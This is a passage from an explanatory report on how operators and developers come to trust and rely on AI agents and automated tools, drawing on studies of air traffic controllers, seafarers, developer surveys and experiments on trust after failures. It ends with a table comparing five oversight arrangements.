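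Air traffic controllers work all day with software that warns them when aircraft may come too close to each other. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed two British operations rooms and training sessions, and talked to 12 controllers. One said that at least half the conflicts a tool pointed out were never real, and that controllers had to get good at weeding those out. Another thought a tool was right 90 per cent of the time and knew where to be careful.

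Procter and Rouncefield call this pattern of higher and lower trust "trust contours". Controllers learn the contours through experience and by swapping tips with colleagues. The study is based on direct observation of skilled people at work, which most research on trust lacks, but it covers existing tools, not AI agents. It also didn't count how many of the ignored warnings were real.

Experience with an agent may not carry over when its model changes. An update could remove some of the weak spots a controller has spent three years learning and add others. Before a plant switches its pump agent to a new model, it could run both versions on last year's cases and show operators where the two versions' answers differ.

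In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed seafarers and nautical students about an assistant for avoiding collisions. They received 66 complete responses, about half from captains or officers of the watch. Participants looked at still images of two traffic situations, first without the assistant's advice and then with it. They found its output easy to understand, with an average rating of 4.1 out of 5 for the first situation, but generally disagreed that they had changed their intended action.

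The participants' own decisions mostly matched the expected ones, and the assistant was always right, so they had little reason to change anything. The survey therefore doesn't show that they ignored good advice. It also can't show whether they would follow good advice when they were wrong or reject bad advice when they were right. The concerns they wrote about included faulty sensor data and junior officers who never learn to judge traffic for themselves.

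### What developers say and what they do

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of about 49,000 developers, 84 per cent used AI tools or planned to, but 46 per cent distrusted the accuracy of the output and 33 per cent trusted it. A year earlier, 31 per cent distrusted it and 43 per cent trusted it.

Logs show growing reliance over a similar period. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, output rose while human review declined. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval more often than beginners did.

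The surveys and logs may describe different people. Suppose 200 of 1,000 developers use agents heavily and 70 per cent of them trust the output, while only 24 per cent of the other 800 do. In a survey of everyone, about 33 per cent would say they trust it, but the agent's logs would mostly record the activity of those 200. People who dislike a coding agent also stop using it, so its experienced users are those who found it worth keeping.

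Pressure from employers, like the target for doubling output at He and colleagues' firm, could make engineers rely on AI more without trusting it more. But pressure can also discourage them from using it. One expert whom Sun and Staron interviewed said developers hesitated to try AI tools because learning them made people look less productive.

Developers may also rely on agents they don't trust because it saves time. Let *T* be the time a task takes by hand, *k* the time it takes to instruct the agent and check its work, and *g* the chance that the work is good. If the work is bad, the developer does the task by hand after all. Using the agent then takes *k* + (1 − *g*)*T* on average, which is less than *T* whenever:

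*k* < *gT*

An agent that is right only half the time is worth using on a one-hour task if instructing it and checking its work takes less than 30 minutes. If instructing and checking take 10 minutes, the task takes 40 minutes on average instead of 60, so a developer could use the agent every day and still truthfully say in a survey that she doesn't trust its output. If they take 40 minutes, the average rises to 70, which would explain why some of the practitioners preferred to write the code themselves.

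The calculation assumes that she catches every bad result. Developers who skip the check are either trusting the agent after all or accepting errors that someone else will have to deal with.

All three explanations are probably true of some developers, but separate surveys and logs can't show how many developers each one fits. Researchers would have to survey and log the same engineers. They could ask each engineer how often the agent is wrong on a given kind of task, measure how often it actually is, and see how often the engineer checks its work. This would also show whether distrust is a problem, since an engineer is right to distrust an agent that is wrong half the time.

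### After a visible failure

A single failure should often change an operator's overall trust in an agent very little. If the agent was right in 95 of 100 cases and gets the next one wrong, its record falls from 95 to about 94 per cent. But if the mistake shows that the agent can't recognise a loose sensor, the operator should trust it much less on any pump that might have one, and about as much as before in other cases.

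People who see an automated system make a mistake often trust it less overall. In experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. In Lee and Moray's earlier work with a simulated plant, operators' trust fell when a fault occurred and recovered only gradually.

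Explaining why an agent failed can restore trust in it, whether or not that trust is warranted. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had people look for soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated aid. After people saw the aid make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. When the researchers explained why it might err, people trusted and relied on it more, even when the trust was unwarranted. A plant that explains a false alarm should therefore also say whether anyone has fixed the cause.

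Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot that made repeated mistakes in a simulated warehouse. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy.

In an emergency, people may follow a machine that has just failed. Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide participants to a room, then staged a fire alarm with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just watched it lose its way. Seeing a machine fail is therefore not enough to make people cautious, particularly when they have little time to think.

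Letting people adjust an algorithm's output can make them more willing to use it. In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict students' test scores and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model. About half chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about seven in ten when they could adjust each forecast a little. The share was nearly the same whether they could adjust forecasts by up to 2, 5 or 10 percentile points.

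Those who could adjust the forecasts also did better, mainly because they used the model more and it forecast better than they did. With a worse model, the same freedom could have led more people to rely on bad forecasts. For the pump, the screen could let the operator change a proposed speed of 90 per cent to anything from 88 to 92. This might stop her from rejecting a sound proposal over a small disagreement, but she must still be able to refuse it altogether, because she may know that the process can't tolerate any cut in pump speed.

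The best reason to trust an agent again is evidence that it has improved. After fixing the agent, the plant could let it diagnose new cases without acting on them, then make recommendations, and only later order inspections again. By the calculation from the aerospace trial, 29 correct diagnoses in a row would support a success rate of at least 90 per cent, provided that the cases resemble those the agent will meet later. The cases should include loose sensors, because another 29 worn bearings would not show whether the agent can now diagnose the fault that made the operators lose trust in it.

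### The five arrangements compared

In the table, correct reliance means following the agent when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

| Arrangement | Effect on trust | Effect on correct reliance | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Largely unmeasured; a high approval rate can reflect habit | Poor when dangerous requests are rare among many harmless ones; may be much better for a few important decisions | Moderate for coding, though the largest experiment is a vendor's own; very thin for plants |
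| Escalation | Needless questions may lower it, but few studies measure this | Answers help agents that lack information; agents rarely ask when they are confidently wrong | Moderate for software, mostly with simulated users; arguments and analogies for plants |
| Records | A clearer display can raise confidence even when people miss an error | People find some errors faster; no clear gain in the number they catch | Weak for coding and web agents, from small studies; better for military simulations |
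| Explanations | A small rise on average | Often more acceptance of advice, right or wrong; real gains where a person can check the reason quickly | Strongest of the five, but few experiments involve engineers at work |
| Feedback | Experience can teach people where a tool fails; the chance to adjust output raises use | Probably helps if people see successes and failures and learn of changes to the agent | Weak: field observation, laboratory forecasting and project experience |
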